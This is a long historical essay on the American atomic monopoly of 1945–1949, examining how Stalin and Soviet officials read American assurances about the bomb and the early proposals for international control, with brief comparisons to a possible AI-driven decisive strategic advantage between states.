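# The American atomic monopoly of 1945–1949 and whether a rival can trust the holder of a decisive advantage

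## What the atomic monopoly was and what the question about trust asks

The American atomic monopoly was the period from July 1945 to 29 August 1949 when only the United States had atomic bombs. It began with a test in the New Mexico desert in the last weeks of the Second World War and ended with a Soviet test in Kazakhstan. During those four years, the two countries' wartime alliance broke down and the Cold War began. American leaders described the bomb as a trust they held for mankind, offered to give it up on certain conditions, and rejected calls to use it against the Soviet Union while they alone had it. The Soviet government distrusted them throughout and built its own bomb. The episode bears on the general question of whether a state with an overwhelming lead, or one that looks overwhelming, can convince its rivals that it means them no harm.

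### From Trinity to the first Soviet test

The US Army built the bomb during the war through the Manhattan Project, with help from British scientists. At 5:30 a.m. on 16 July 1945, project staff exploded a plutonium device on top of a steel tower in the Trinity test. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), a short history from the US Department of Energy, puts the blast at 18.6 kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT), while OSTI's *The Trinity Test*, adapted from an earlier edition of the same history, puts it at 21. On 6 August an American bomber dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima, and on 9 August another dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki. By Gosling's figures, the Hiroshima bomb killed 70,000 people at once and 140,000 in total by the end of the year, and the Nagasaki bomb killed 40,000 at once and 70,000 in total by January 1946. A rival judging whether the United States would show restraint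 therefore had to consider that it had already used the bomb on two cities.

A handful of people made most of the relevant decisions. Harry Truman became president when Franklin Roosevelt died in April 1945. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, oversaw the bomb project and briefed Truman on it. James Byrnes sat on the Interim Committee, which advised on the use of the bomb and on postwar policy, and became secretary of state that July. Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, presented the American proposal for international control, under which an international body would take over dangerous atomic activities from national governments. In the Soviet Union, Joseph Stalin made all the important decisions. Vyacheslav Molotov was foreign minister for most of the period. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret-police chief, ran the Soviet bomb project, and Andrei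 Gromyko answered Baruch at the United Nations.

Most of the dates up to the start of 1947 follow Gosling's chronology.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 April 1945 | Roosevelt dies and Truman becomes president |
| 31 May – 1 June 1945 | The Interim Committee discusses the use of the bomb and policy after the war |
| 16 July 1945 | Trinity test |
| 24 July 1945 | At the Potsdam conference, Truman tells Stalin that the United States has a powerful new weapon |
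| 6 and 9 August 1945 | American bombers destroy much of Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 14 August 1945 | Japan surrenders |
| 15 November 1945 | The American, British and Canadian leaders issue a joint declaration on atomic energy |
| 14 June 1946 | Baruch presents the American plan at the United Nations |
| July 1946 | The United States explodes two more bombs, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific |
| End of December 1946 | The Soviet Union abstains in the vote on the Baruch Plan |
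| 1 January 1947 | A civilian commission takes over the American programme from the army |
| 6 November 1947 | Molotov says that the secret of the bomb is no longer a secret |
| June 1948 | Soviet forces close the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin |
| 29 August 1949 | First Soviet test |
| 23 September 1949 | Truman announces that the Soviet Union has set off an atomic explosion |

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, argued that the American lead in atomic weapons would last three or four years at most. When Truman announced the Soviet test in September 1949, he recalled that the joint declaration of November 1945 had said no single nation could in fact have a monopoly of atomic weapons (Truman Library, 1949). The timing still came as a shock. According to William Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear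 Test, September 1949*, the test came one to four years sooner than American analysts had expected. Burr describes how American aircraft over the North Pacific picked up radioactive traces on their air filters. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and the previous 111 had natural causes.

The monopoly was temporary, and both governments knew it. A holder whose lead will expire has a reason to use it while it lasts. The rival can work this out too, and so has the most to fear in the years just before it catches up.

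### Why the material set the pace

An atomic bomb needs fissile material, whose atoms split when struck by a neutron and release more neutrons that split further atoms. Below a certain quantity, the critical mass, this chain reaction dies out. The Davidson Institute, an Israeli science-education body, puts the critical mass at between a few kilograms and a few tens of kilograms for most such materials. Even these small amounts were extraordinarily hard to get in the 1940s. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the fissile kind, uranium-235, and it is chemically identical to the rest, so ordinary chemical processes cannot separate it. The Manhattan Project had to sort the atoms by a tiny difference in weight, in some of the largest factories then in existence. The other route was to make plutonium by irradiating uranium in a reactor and then separate it chemically, but a graphite reactor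 of the time took about 50 tonnes of uranium. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that 60 per cent of the American budget went to Oak Ridge, where the uranium plants stood, 20 per cent to the plutonium works at Hanford, and 4 per cent to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. In July 1945 the United States still had only enough enriched uranium for one bomb.

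The Soviet Union faced the same obstacle with less to work with. Its spies had passed on much of the science by 1943, when, as Ord reports, its physicists had only a couple of tonnes of uranium. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore. Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet programme's scientific head, estimated that uranium found by Soviet forces in defeated Germany brought the first Soviet plutonium reactor forward by about a year. In September 1949 the Soviet news agency Tass insisted that Molotov had told the truth in November 1947 and that the Soviet Union had possessed the secret of the weapon even then, according to *Grave Doubts Held*, a New Zealand newspaper report archived by Papers Past. Even if that was true, the Soviet Union did not explode a bomb until nearly two years after Molotov's statement.

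So the American lead was in factories and ore. The Interim Committee had understood this in June 1945. After hearing from the industrialists who had built the plants, it estimated that the United States was three to ten years ahead of the Soviet Union in production facilities. Secrecy could extend that lead somewhat but not make it permanent. The same shortage of factories and ore that held back the Soviet Union also kept the American stockpile small.

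### A decisive lead and a lead that looks decisive

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a similar idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), where a "decisive strategic advantage" is a lead sufficient for "complete world domination". The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that dominating the world may require far more than being able to threaten it with destruction.

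In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, readers argued about whether the United States met the standard in 1945. One thought it could have gained control of the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and quickly following with more. Another answered that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, that the bombers would have had to get past Soviet air defences, and that the Red Army would probably have advanced across the rest of Europe after the loss of a few cities. These are informal arguments about a hypothetical war, but the small American stockpile makes the second view more plausible, at least for the first years.

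A perceived decisive advantage is a lead that a rival believes is decisive, or soon will be, whether or not it is. The rival acts on the belief, so a mistaken belief can do as much damage as a correct one. Patell and Guest (2026) start from this point in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure its adversaries about powerful AI. They doubt that AI will yield a decisive advantage, but think that foreign governments might fear one enough to attack first.

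Such an attack would be a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects a rival to be stronger later. A preemptive war answers an attack that a state thinks is imminent. A government that bombs enemy aircraft as they fuel for a raid acts preemptively. If it bombs a reactor that could not produce a weapon for another five years, it acts preventively, and it has to justify killing people over a danger that may never arrive. Patell and Guest worry that the state that is behind might strike before the leader gets further ahead. During the atomic monopoly, however, the loudest calls came from people who wanted the leading state, the United States, to act or threaten to act before the Soviet Union caught up.

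Writers on AI return to these four years because some of them expect a comparable lead to come from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe the fear that AI that helps to build better AI could quickly put one state far ahead of the others, and that the mere prospect could start an arms race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of such a race, quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses the phrase "strategic monopoly" for a position that would leave rivals subject to one state's will. The years from 1945 to 1949 come close to a test of that situation, because the holder professed good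 intentions and its rival had to decide what to make of them. But they are only one case, and the likeness is partial. Ord, who studied the making of the bomb with later technologies in mind, recommends treating it like a traveller's report from a neighbouring country, which can warn of dangers but can't be used as a map.

### What a rival would have to trust

"Trust" covers several expectations, and a rival can hold one without the others. The most basic is that the holder will not attack. Stalin had to judge whether American bombers would some day do to Moscow what they had done to Hiroshima. The United States did not attack, but he could not know that in advance. A year of peace did not settle the question in 1946, because the Americans might have refrained on principle or because they had too few bombs. If they had held back for lack of bombs, they might attack once the stockpile grew.

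The question about trust also covers whether the holder will practice atomic diplomacy, which means using possession of the bomb, openly or tacitly, to win political concessions. American leaders considered this before they had a working bomb. Gosling recounts that on 6 June 1945 Truman and Stimson agreed that they might later get concessions from the Soviet Union in return for technical information. At Potsdam six weeks later, Stimson read Truman the full report on Trinity and found the president "tremendously pepped up". Gosling writes that the test stiffened Truman's resolve, and that Truman refused Stalin's new demands over Turkey and the Mediterranean. Refusing a demand is milder than extorting a concession, and Truman might have refused without the bomb. But a rival would have had trouble telling firmness from pressure, and a president could sincerely rule out an attack while bargaining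 harder because of the weapon.

A rival must also consider whether the holder's successors will be as restrained, which Patell and Guest call the "type shift" problem. Theorists of bargaining use "type" to mean a state's hidden characteristics, such as how much it would like to dominate its rivals, and they usually assume in their models that the type stays fixed. But governments change hands, and people who gain great power may come to want different things from it. Roosevelt, with whom Stalin had dealt throughout the American war, died in April 1945. Control of the bomb passed to Truman, who as vice president had known so little of the secret war effort that Stimson had to explain the project from the beginning. In July Winston Churchill lost an election during the Potsdam conference, and Clement Attlee became prime minister. Stimson left office in September. Truman could at best give assurances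 about his own intentions, and he would face the voters in 1948.

The question about successors is the hardest of the three for even an honest holder to answer. A president can refrain from attacking and keep the bomb out of negotiations, but has no obvious way to vouch for whoever comes next.

The United States saw itself as a benevolent holder of the atomic monopoly, meaning one that did not intend to use its lead to harm or dominate others. Whether that description was fair is part of the question. The United States offered international control and did not attack the Soviet Union, which supports the description. But the Interim Committee also concluded in May 1945 that the country should try to keep its superiority in nuclear weapons in case relations with other countries worsened, and Stimson told Truman that, without an international agreement, it should go on producing as much fissile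 material as it could. Either a cautious government with no aggressive designs or an ambitious one might well have done the same. Truman and Stimson had also agreed that the president would stall if anyone raised atomic weapons at Potsdam. When Truman approached Stalin there on the evening of 24 July, he mentioned a powerful new weapon without saying what kind, though Soviet agents had been reporting on the project since 1942.

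## 1945–1946: how Stalin and his officials read the American bomb

On Navy Day, 27 October 1945, President Truman told a crowd in New York's Central Park that the atomic bomb threatened no other nation. He said the United States regarded its possession of "this new power of destruction" as "a sacred trust" and would not violate that trust. He hoped the world would one day outlaw atomic weapons. Time's *The Presidency Power Peace* puts the crowd at perhaps a million. Truman had commissioned an aircraft carrier that morning, and after the speech he reviewed 47 warships in the Hudson River while more than 1,200 naval aircraft passed overhead.

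A Soviet reader could find other parts of the speech less reassuring. *Stalin, the Politburo, and the Onset of the Cold War, 1945-1946* (Resis 1988) notes that Truman meant to keep the world's largest navy and one of its largest air forces, claimed a right to foreign bases, and intended to keep the bomb's secrets until the world could safely outlaw it. He also refused to recognise any government that a foreign power had imposed, a reference to the governments the Soviet Union was backing in Romania and Bulgaria. Earlier that month TASS had relayed his statement that the United States did not intend to tell other countries how to make the bomb. Time's *The Nations Big Two* said the Russians "would have to trust the peace-loving U.S." It added that Moscow could have justified its own armed forces in nearly the same words, by replacing the Western Hemisphere with the countries on its borders.

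*Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, printed Truman's principles and the passage on the bomb without comment, but left out the reference to foreign bases. Molotov replied ten days later, in his speech for the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. According to Resis, he warned against exploiting the bomb in international affairs, argued that no country could keep a technical secret to itself for long, and predicted that the Soviet Union would have atomic energy "and many other things, too". He was in effect promising to end the monopoly that Truman had pledged to hold as a good trustee.

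Stalin's public speeches are a poor guide to what he thought, and the private record is thin. In the Cold War International History Project Bulletin's *Soviet Nuclear History* (1994), the historian David Holloway explains that Stalin and Beria kept nuclear decisions to themselves and allowed little discussion even inside the government. Participants later wrote memoirs, but many had known only their own part of the project, and censors influenced what they published. One volume of memories of Kurchatov, published in 1988, never mentions Beria, although Beria was in charge of Kurchatov's work. It therefore matters whether evidence dates from 1945 or from recollections thirty years later.

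### Potsdam, Hiroshima and the decision to build

Accounts differ on how Stalin responded when Truman briefly told him about the new weapon at Potsdam on 24 July 1945. Truman remembered Stalin hoping that the Americans would use it against Japan. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, who was standing nearby, remembered only a "thank you". Stalin's interpreter remembered him nodding without speaking. Holloway, who compares these accounts in *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), doubts that the news itself surprised Stalin, who had signed papers expanding the Soviet project. A Soviet document from the time, based on agents' reports, gave 10 July as the date of the American test and five kilotons as the expected force, though historians are not sure when Stalin saw it.

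Three Soviet participants, Molotov, Gromyko and Marshal Georgy Zhukov, later described what Stalin said in private after Truman's remark. In all three memoirs, he says roughly that the Soviet project must go faster or the Americans will use the bomb to shape the postwar settlement. Their agreement gives the account some support, but all three wrote long afterwards, knowing how events had turned out, and Holloway thinks historians should treat Gromyko's memoirs in particular with caution. The Soviet leadership's actions at the time fit the memoirs less well. At the Yalta conference in February, Roosevelt and Churchill had promised Stalin the southern half of Sakhalin, the Kuril Islands and special rights in Manchuria if he joined the war against Japan. A weapon that could end that war early put those gains at risk, yet Holloway finds no change in the Soviet timetable after Potsdam.

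After Hiroshima, Stalin moved the Soviet attack on Japanese forces forward by forty-eight hours, for fear that Japan would surrender first. According to Holloway's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, Stalin and his colleagues thought the Americans had aimed the bomb at them as well as at Japan. They believed Japan was close to defeat anyway, so they thought the bombing was unnecessary and concluded that it was meant to deprive the Soviet Union of its gains in the Far East and make it more amenable in Europe. The earlier attack date is good evidence that Stalin worried about the Far East. The claim that Soviet leaders also saw the bomb as an attempt to intimidate them over Europe rests more on Holloway's reading of how Stalin behaved in the following months.

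On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that made a modest research project the first priority of the Soviet state. The decree set up a special committee of nine, two of them scientists, and an agency to build and run the plants. In May, Beria and Kurchatov had asked for about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory, and Holloway estimates that the whole project then employed about a thousand people at most. By 1951, according to official figures, it employed more than 600,000, including some 200,000 who mined uranium in Eastern Europe, mostly in East Germany. Although the war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and wrecked the European part of Russia, officials called the bomb "Problem Number One" in internal papers.

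Kurchatov took handwritten notes at a meeting with Stalin on the evening of 25 January 1946, with Molotov and Beria present. Stalin told him to work "on a Russian scale" and not to look for the cheapest path, and promised that the state could give several thousand people a very good life, with dachas and cars. The extracts in the Cold War International History Project Bulletin deal only with how to get the bomb built and don't mention American intentions or a war, so they show how much Stalin wanted a bomb but not why. They also show that he was pressing ahead a month after agreeing to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

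### Fear of attack and fear of pressure

Holloway argues that Stalin expected the United States to use atomic diplomacy to press him over Europe and Asia, but finds little sign that he expected an attack soon. American soldiers were going home and nobody wanted another war. Stalin thought the next great war would come in twenty or thirty years, once Germany and Japan had recovered, much as the Second World War had followed the First. In Holloway's account, Soviet policy therefore aimed to build a bomb as quickly as possible and, until then, to keep the Americans from gaining any diplomatic advantage from theirs.

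Stalin's aim of denying the Americans any advantage from the bomb made compromise riskier for him. Suppose he had been willing, for ordinary reasons, to give way a little over Bulgaria. Before Hiroshima, he could have traded that concession for something he wanted more. Afterwards, the Americans might conclude that the bomb had moved him and make further demands. As Holloway describes Stalin's reasoning, any concession would look like proof that atomic diplomacy was working. Every concession now meant giving up more than the thing conceded, so even if no American ever made a threat, the safe course was to be harder to deal with than before.

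The London meeting of foreign ministers, which opened on 11 September 1945, shows this best because Stalin was directing Molotov by telegram. *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…* (Pechatnov, 1999) contains long extracts from their correspondence. The ministers had come to draft peace treaties with Germany's former allies. Byrnes and Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, would not discuss treaties with Romania and Bulgaria until those countries had broader governments. The Americans would not discuss an Allied council to supervise the occupation of Japan, and neither Western government would let the Soviet Union take over Tripolitania, a former Italian colony in Libya. On 12 September Stalin told Molotov to make no concessions over Romania. The next day he added that the Soviet side should not fear a meeting that ended without decisions.

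Molotov had allowed France and China to take part in all the discussions. Stalin rebuked him for it on 21 September, and Molotov startled the other ministers by demanding that they reverse the arrangement. Work on the treaties stopped. On 27 September Stalin warned him that the Allies were "pressing on you to break your will", ordered him to stand completely firm, and said that a failed conference would be a failure for Byrnes. Molotov agreed the next day, in *Molotov telegram to Stalin* (1945), that failure was better than significant concessions, and reported that he had accused the United States of wanting to play the dictator. But he still wanted to negotiate if the Americans gave way over either the Balkans or Japan. They didn't, and the conference broke up at the start of October without a communiqué.

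None of the telegrams that Pechatnov quotes from London mentions the bomb. Pechatnov makes the connection himself, arguing that Stalin's instinct was to be especially tough in order to devalue the new American asset. That is plausible, and others made the same connection at the time. A Soviet digest of foreign news from October 1945, now in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, reported that Senator Hatch of New Mexico had asked what influence the bomb had had on the London meeting. But Stalin wanted to control Romania and Bulgaria regardless of the bomb, and the two governments would probably have quarrelled over them without it. The telegrams document the unyielding conduct that Holloway describes, but not how much of it the bomb caused.

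An American security offer made in London failed to reassure Stalin. On 20 September Byrnes proposed a treaty to keep Germany disarmed for 20 to 25 years. The Soviet Union had just survived a German invasion, so the treaty addressed its most obvious fear. Molotov wanted to pursue it if the Americans made concessions on the Balkans. Stalin replied that the proposal had four purposes: to distract the Soviet Union from the Far East, to get Soviet consent to an equal American role in Europe, to devalue Moscow's existing alliances there, and to undermine any future ones. He told Molotov to demand a matching treaty against Japan first, which Pechatnov interprets as a way to kill the idea.

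Stalin soon had reason to think his method worked. In late November Byrnes proposed a new meeting in Moscow, without France or China. On 9 December Stalin told his closest colleagues that the West had retreated, and that they would get nothing serious from partners like the United States and Britain by giving in to intimidation. He demanded a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness". The Moscow conference that month brought the governments of Romania and Bulgaria closer to Western recognition in return for small changes in their membership.

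By then Stalin had also made an example of Molotov, whom he accused of yielding to American pressure and of courting popularity abroad by loosening the censorship of foreign reporters. Three members of the leadership read the charges to Molotov and reported that he had shed some tears. After that, a Soviet official who took an American offer at face value put himself at risk. At dinner with Byrnes in Paris the following May, Molotov delivered a tirade against American imperialism that closely followed Stalin's instructions. The Americans thought he was angry because they wouldn't make a deal over Trieste.

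Stalin could still compromise when he chose to. In June 1946 he told Molotov not to wreck the Paris talks over Trieste, and gave him a series of fallback positions. He wanted agreements, but he didn't want anyone to think the United States had won them with the bomb.

### Belittling the bomb in public

The same concern explains why Soviet leaders played down a weapon they were working hard to copy. At the Moscow conference, Soviet diplomats put atomic energy at the bottom of the agenda. Holloway, whose book is summarised in Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), interprets this as an attempt to appear unconcerned. At a Kremlin reception on Christmas Eve, Molotov went further and jokingly asked James Conant to show the guests the atomic bomb in his waistcoat pocket. Stalin cut him off, said the bomb was too serious to joke about, and praised the scientists who had made it. The American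 diplomat Charles Bohlen wrote in his memoirs that Stalin gave the bomb serious consideration from then on. But as Pechatnov points out, the August decree shows that Stalin had already been doing so for months.

In 1946 Stalin told the journalist Alexander Werth that atomic bombs were there to frighten people with weak nerves. But in April of that year Smith (1946), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, reported that Soviet officials and citizens rarely dared to mention atomic energy to foreigners, which suggests that they were not indifferent to it. In September Durbrow (1946), in *The Chargé in the Soviet Union (Durbrow) to the Secretary of State*, passed on an alleged account of Soviet bomb tests near Chita, in Siberia, which he and the embassy's military and naval attachés thought somebody had invented for a foreign audience. Stalin's remark and the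 rumour, if it was planted, would both have helped make the American monopoly look less useful than Washington hoped.

Stalin's speech at Moscow's Bolshoi Theatre on 9 February 1946 is contemporary evidence that he did not expect an early attack. Following Lenin, he argued that capitalism breeds wars, but he allowed three or more five-year plans for making the Soviet Union safe against "any contingency". Resis infers that he expected the capitalist countries to fight one another first and to leave the Soviet Union alone for at least fifteen years. The Soviet leadership thought it was resisting intimidation. Two days before the speech, Georgy Malenkov, one of Stalin's likely successors, had told foreigners to stop trying to frighten the Soviet people, who did not frighten easily. Many people in Washington, however, thought Stalin sounded as if he was preparing to attack, and Justice William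 Douglas of the Supreme Court called the speech a declaration of World War III.

Nikolai Novikov, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, set out the darkest official reading on 27 September 1946. His long dispatch, reproduced with Molotov's underlining in *The Novikov Telegram* (1946), opens by claiming that postwar American policy shows "a striving for world supremacy". In a passage reprinted in the reference article *Novikov, Nikolai V*, he told Moscow that the United States was preparing for a future war against the Soviet Union, the main obstacle to American world domination. This is consistent with Holloway, since Novikov described preparations, not an imminent attack. It is less clear whether Novikov believed what he wrote. Lawrence explains in *After WWII* that Soviet intelligence had obtained the "long telegram" that the American diplomat George Kennan sent from Moscow in February,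 and that the Soviet leadership ordered Novikov to write something comparable. An ambassador who knew what had happened to Molotov would also have known which conclusions were safe. The telegram is therefore good evidence of what senior officials wanted to read, which in a dictatorship can shape policy as much as what they privately think.

### What the spies reported

Soviet spies gave Moscow detailed information about the bomb. In the autumn of 1941 John Cairncross, a Soviet spy in Britain, passed on a report in which British scientists concluded that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked at Los Alamos from 1944, explained why plutonium was difficult to use and described the American plutonium bomb in detail. Kurchatov and his chief designer, Yulii Khariton, based the first Soviet bomb on that description because they were under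 orders to hurry. Carnegie Quarterly reports estimates that, without the spies, the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952.

Later memoirs have exaggerated what Soviet spies obtained. Pavel Sudoplatov, who ran the Soviet department that collated atomic intelligence, claimed that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, and the physicists Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Niels Bohr had knowingly handed over secrets. Holloway considers the claim dubious. In Bohr's case, the evidence against it is a report Beria sent Stalin on a Soviet physicist's visit to Bohr in November 1945. Writing in the Cold War International History Project Bulletin, Holloway reads the report as showing that Bohr told his visitor nothing that the American government had not already published.

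The Soviet Union had a source inside Los Alamos, but the reports did not remove the uncertainty that helps make an adversary frightening. The information was so good that Beria suspected for years that it was a trap meant to lure the Soviet Union into wasting money. Neither he nor Stalin acted on it urgently until the bombing of Hiroshima confirmed it. Even afterwards Beria did not trust his own scientists. When they tested their bomb in 1949, he drove straight to a physicist who had watched the American tests at Bikini and asked whether the explosion had looked the same.

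The spies' reports were also mostly about devices, but Stalin needed to know how the Americans would behave. Accounts differ on whether he had even learned of the plan to bomb Japan. According to Carnegie Quarterly, Fuchs had reported it, but Holloway said in 2018 that he had seen no document showing that Moscow knew. No spy could find out what Truman would demand two years later, because Truman did not know either. Fuchs did tell Moscow that the Americans had only a handful of bombs after the war, but this was reassuring only while the stockpile stayed that small.

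Better information about the holder of a lead reassures a rival only if the holder's actions are reassuring, and some of the intelligence Stalin received gave him good grounds for suspicion. Soviet agents learned that the United States was trying to keep uranium out of Soviet hands while the two countries were still allies. American troops removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was due to pass to Soviet occupation. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had American aircraft bomb the plant north of Berlin that made uranium metal for the Germans, and Moscow knew about that too. Stalin could reasonably conclude that the Americans meant to keep the bomb to themselves, and Groves did intend this.

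The spying also hurt the Soviet Union's relations with the United States. The Canadian authorities' discovery of a Soviet atomic spy ring was one of the grievances that persuaded American officials to take a harder line in early 1946.

### Where the distrust came from

Historians have long argued about how far the United States was responsible for this. Gar Alperovitz argued in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) that American leaders used the bomb against Japan largely to make the Soviet Union more manageable after the war. Many later historians make the more modest claim that the effect on Moscow was a welcome bonus, not the main purpose. If either version is right, Stalin read Hiroshima at least partly correctly. The best evidence concerns Byrnes, who opposed telling Stalin about the bomb in advance and, according to Holloway, thought he could use it to put political pressure on the Soviet Union.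 Between Hiroshima and June 1946, the two governments held no talks about what the bomb meant for them, apart from arranging the United Nations commission.

There is more evidence that American officials hoped the bomb would win concessions than that they used it to press for them. Stalin was right about what Byrnes wanted, but if he supposed that there was a plan behind it, he was wrong. Holloway's book, as Carnegie Quarterly quotes it, concludes that Washington devised no clear strategy for using the bomb to win concessions. Byrnes left London with nothing and then compromised in Moscow, and Truman later said that he had scolded Byrnes for "babying the Soviets".

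Resis also puts much of the blame on Washington, but for different reasons. He shows that Soviet leaders disagreed in public speeches in February 1946. Malenkov wanted to put heavy industry first, as if war might come soon. Andrei Zhdanov, the leadership's specialist in ideology, called for more consumer goods, which made sense only if relations with the West stayed tolerable. Resis concludes that Moscow had not yet settled on a policy, and that American officials who saw only menace misread it. He wrote before the archives opened, and Stalin's telegrams weaken his argument. They show Stalin attacking "servility before foreign figures" among his colleagues in November 1945, three months before the speeches. Zhdanov may therefore have had more freedom to call for consumer goods than any Soviet leader had to trust the Americans.

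The telegrams are the best evidence for historians who emphasize Stalin's character and regime. He wrote the remark about servility because *Pravda* had printed a speech in which Winston Churchill praised him as a great man. Stalin told his colleagues that Churchill was covering up his hostility to the Soviet Union. Someone who thought an ally's praise concealed hostility was unlikely to believe that the Americans held the bomb as a sacred trust. The Soviet response to the renewed American offer of a treaty on Germany is even stronger evidence. In May 1946 the Soviet leadership asked 38 senior officials for written opinions on the offer, and nearly all favored rejecting it. The veteran diplomat Maxim Litvinov explained that if such treaties guaranteed Soviet security, many of the claims that had caused quarrels with the West would lose their justification. According to Pechatnov, others feared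 that the treaty would oblige the Red Army to leave Germany and then Poland. On this reasoning, a reliable American assurance would itself be a problem, because it would remove the justification for things that the Soviet government wanted to keep.

In his long telegram, Kennan took this line of thought to its limit, tracing Soviet hostility to an instinctive insecurity that no agreement could cure. Frank Roberts, his British counterpart and friend in Moscow, thought just as badly of the regime but believed that hard bargaining could still settle particular disputes. The agreements of December 1945 and Stalin's flexibility over Trieste suggest that Roberts was closer to the truth. Ideology also cannot explain the timing of the Soviet atomic project's expansion. Between 5 and 20 August 1945, the project went from having perhaps a thousand staff to being the state's first priority, while Lenin's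 theory of war stayed the same.

The balance of power had changed in those two weeks, and Holloway puts most weight on this. In his view, the danger for Stalin was the American monopoly rather than the bomb itself, and the obvious remedy was a Soviet bomb. Even if Truman had renounced atomic diplomacy, Stalin would still have had to reckon with a weapon he did not have. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008), also treat the weapon itself as a cause of the rivalry, because neither government could safely leave it in the other's hands. The order of events favours this explanation. Stalin signed the decree before the London meeting, before Truman spoke of a sacred trust, and before any American had asked him for anything with the bomb in the background. But the shift in the balance cannot explain why he turned down a treaty to keep Germany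 disarmed, or why he humiliated Molotov for being pleasant to foreign journalists. His regime and his ambitions in Europe explain those actions better.

Holloway began his research inclined to agree with Bohr, who had wanted the Americans to tell Stalin about the bomb before they used it and to treat it as a common danger. By the end he no longer thought that Stalin would have responded as Bohr hoped, or that anything Truman said would have stopped the Soviet project. He still thinks Truman should have told Stalin plainly at Potsdam what the weapon was and that the two of them would have to discuss it after the war. Holloway believes this might have eased some of the hostility that followed, but adds that Stalin might have heard it as a threat.

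## 1944–1948: the offer of international control and the Soviet answer

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August to tell Stalin about the bomb, about a year before the first one was built (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). He argued that any advantage from the weapon would be temporary, while the danger would be permanent. He hoped that an early approach to Moscow would remove some of the causes of distrust, but he saw that safety would require more openness about industry and military preparations than great powers had ever accepted. Churchill was hostile. Roosevelt was friendlier, but in September the two leaders agreed to keep the project secret and to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, particularly to the Russians.

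In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, raised the question of trust again, this time about the coming atomic attack on Japan. The Franck report warned that if the United States prepared the bomb in secret and then used it without notice, other countries would find it hard to believe that it wanted to abolish such weapons. The report recommended demonstrating the bomb to United Nations observers in a desert or on a barren island. A panel of scientific advisers that included Oppenheimer answered that it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. Moscow's reaction to Hiroshima partly bears out the report's warning, although a demonstration would have revealed the same weapon and might also have frightened Stalin.

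Stimson came to a similar view late. In June he had talked with Truman about trading atomic information for Soviet concessions. On 11 September, the day the foreign ministers began their meeting in London, he sent the president a memorandum that abandoned the idea. He no longer thought the United States could use the bomb to pressure the Soviet system into changing. If the Americans went on negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", he wrote, Soviet suspicion would grow. He proposed that the United States consult the British and then take an offer directly to Moscow. The United States would stop work on bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same, it would lock away the bombs it had, and none of the three would use one unless all three agreed. He advised against making the offer through a large international conference, because he thought the Soviet government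 would not take that seriously.

Stimson offered no means of checking that the Soviet Union had stopped. He relied on the maxim that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him". *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) quotes the Los Alamos historian Nic Lewis on Stimson's more practical argument that nobody can hide a fact of nature, and that trying to would encourage the Soviets to build a bomb secretly. They were already doing so when Stimson wrote, as Stalin had signed his decree three weeks earlier.

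Truman did not follow Stimson's advice. He reached an agreement with the prime ministers of Britain and Canada in November before approaching Moscow. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, cites the view that this order looked like a conspiracy to the Soviet leadership. When Byrnes raised the subject in Moscow in December, the Soviets surprised him by accepting a United Nations commission on atomic energy with one major change. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, they insisted that the commission answer to the Security Council, where they had a veto, on matters of security. Wu explains that Moscow in return accepted an American demand that the work proceed in stages, each building confidence for the next. The General Assembly created the commission on 24 January 1946 without a dissenting vote. Its founding terms already included the two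 issues on which negotiations would later stall, the veto and the stages.

### Why inspectors would not be enough

Byrnes needed a proposal, so in January 1946 he set up a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. Its other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former War Department official. The committee appointed a board of five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power and development agency. Three of the others were business executives and the fifth was Oppenheimer, whose lead the board followed. After seven weeks of almost full-time work, the board set out its scheme in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

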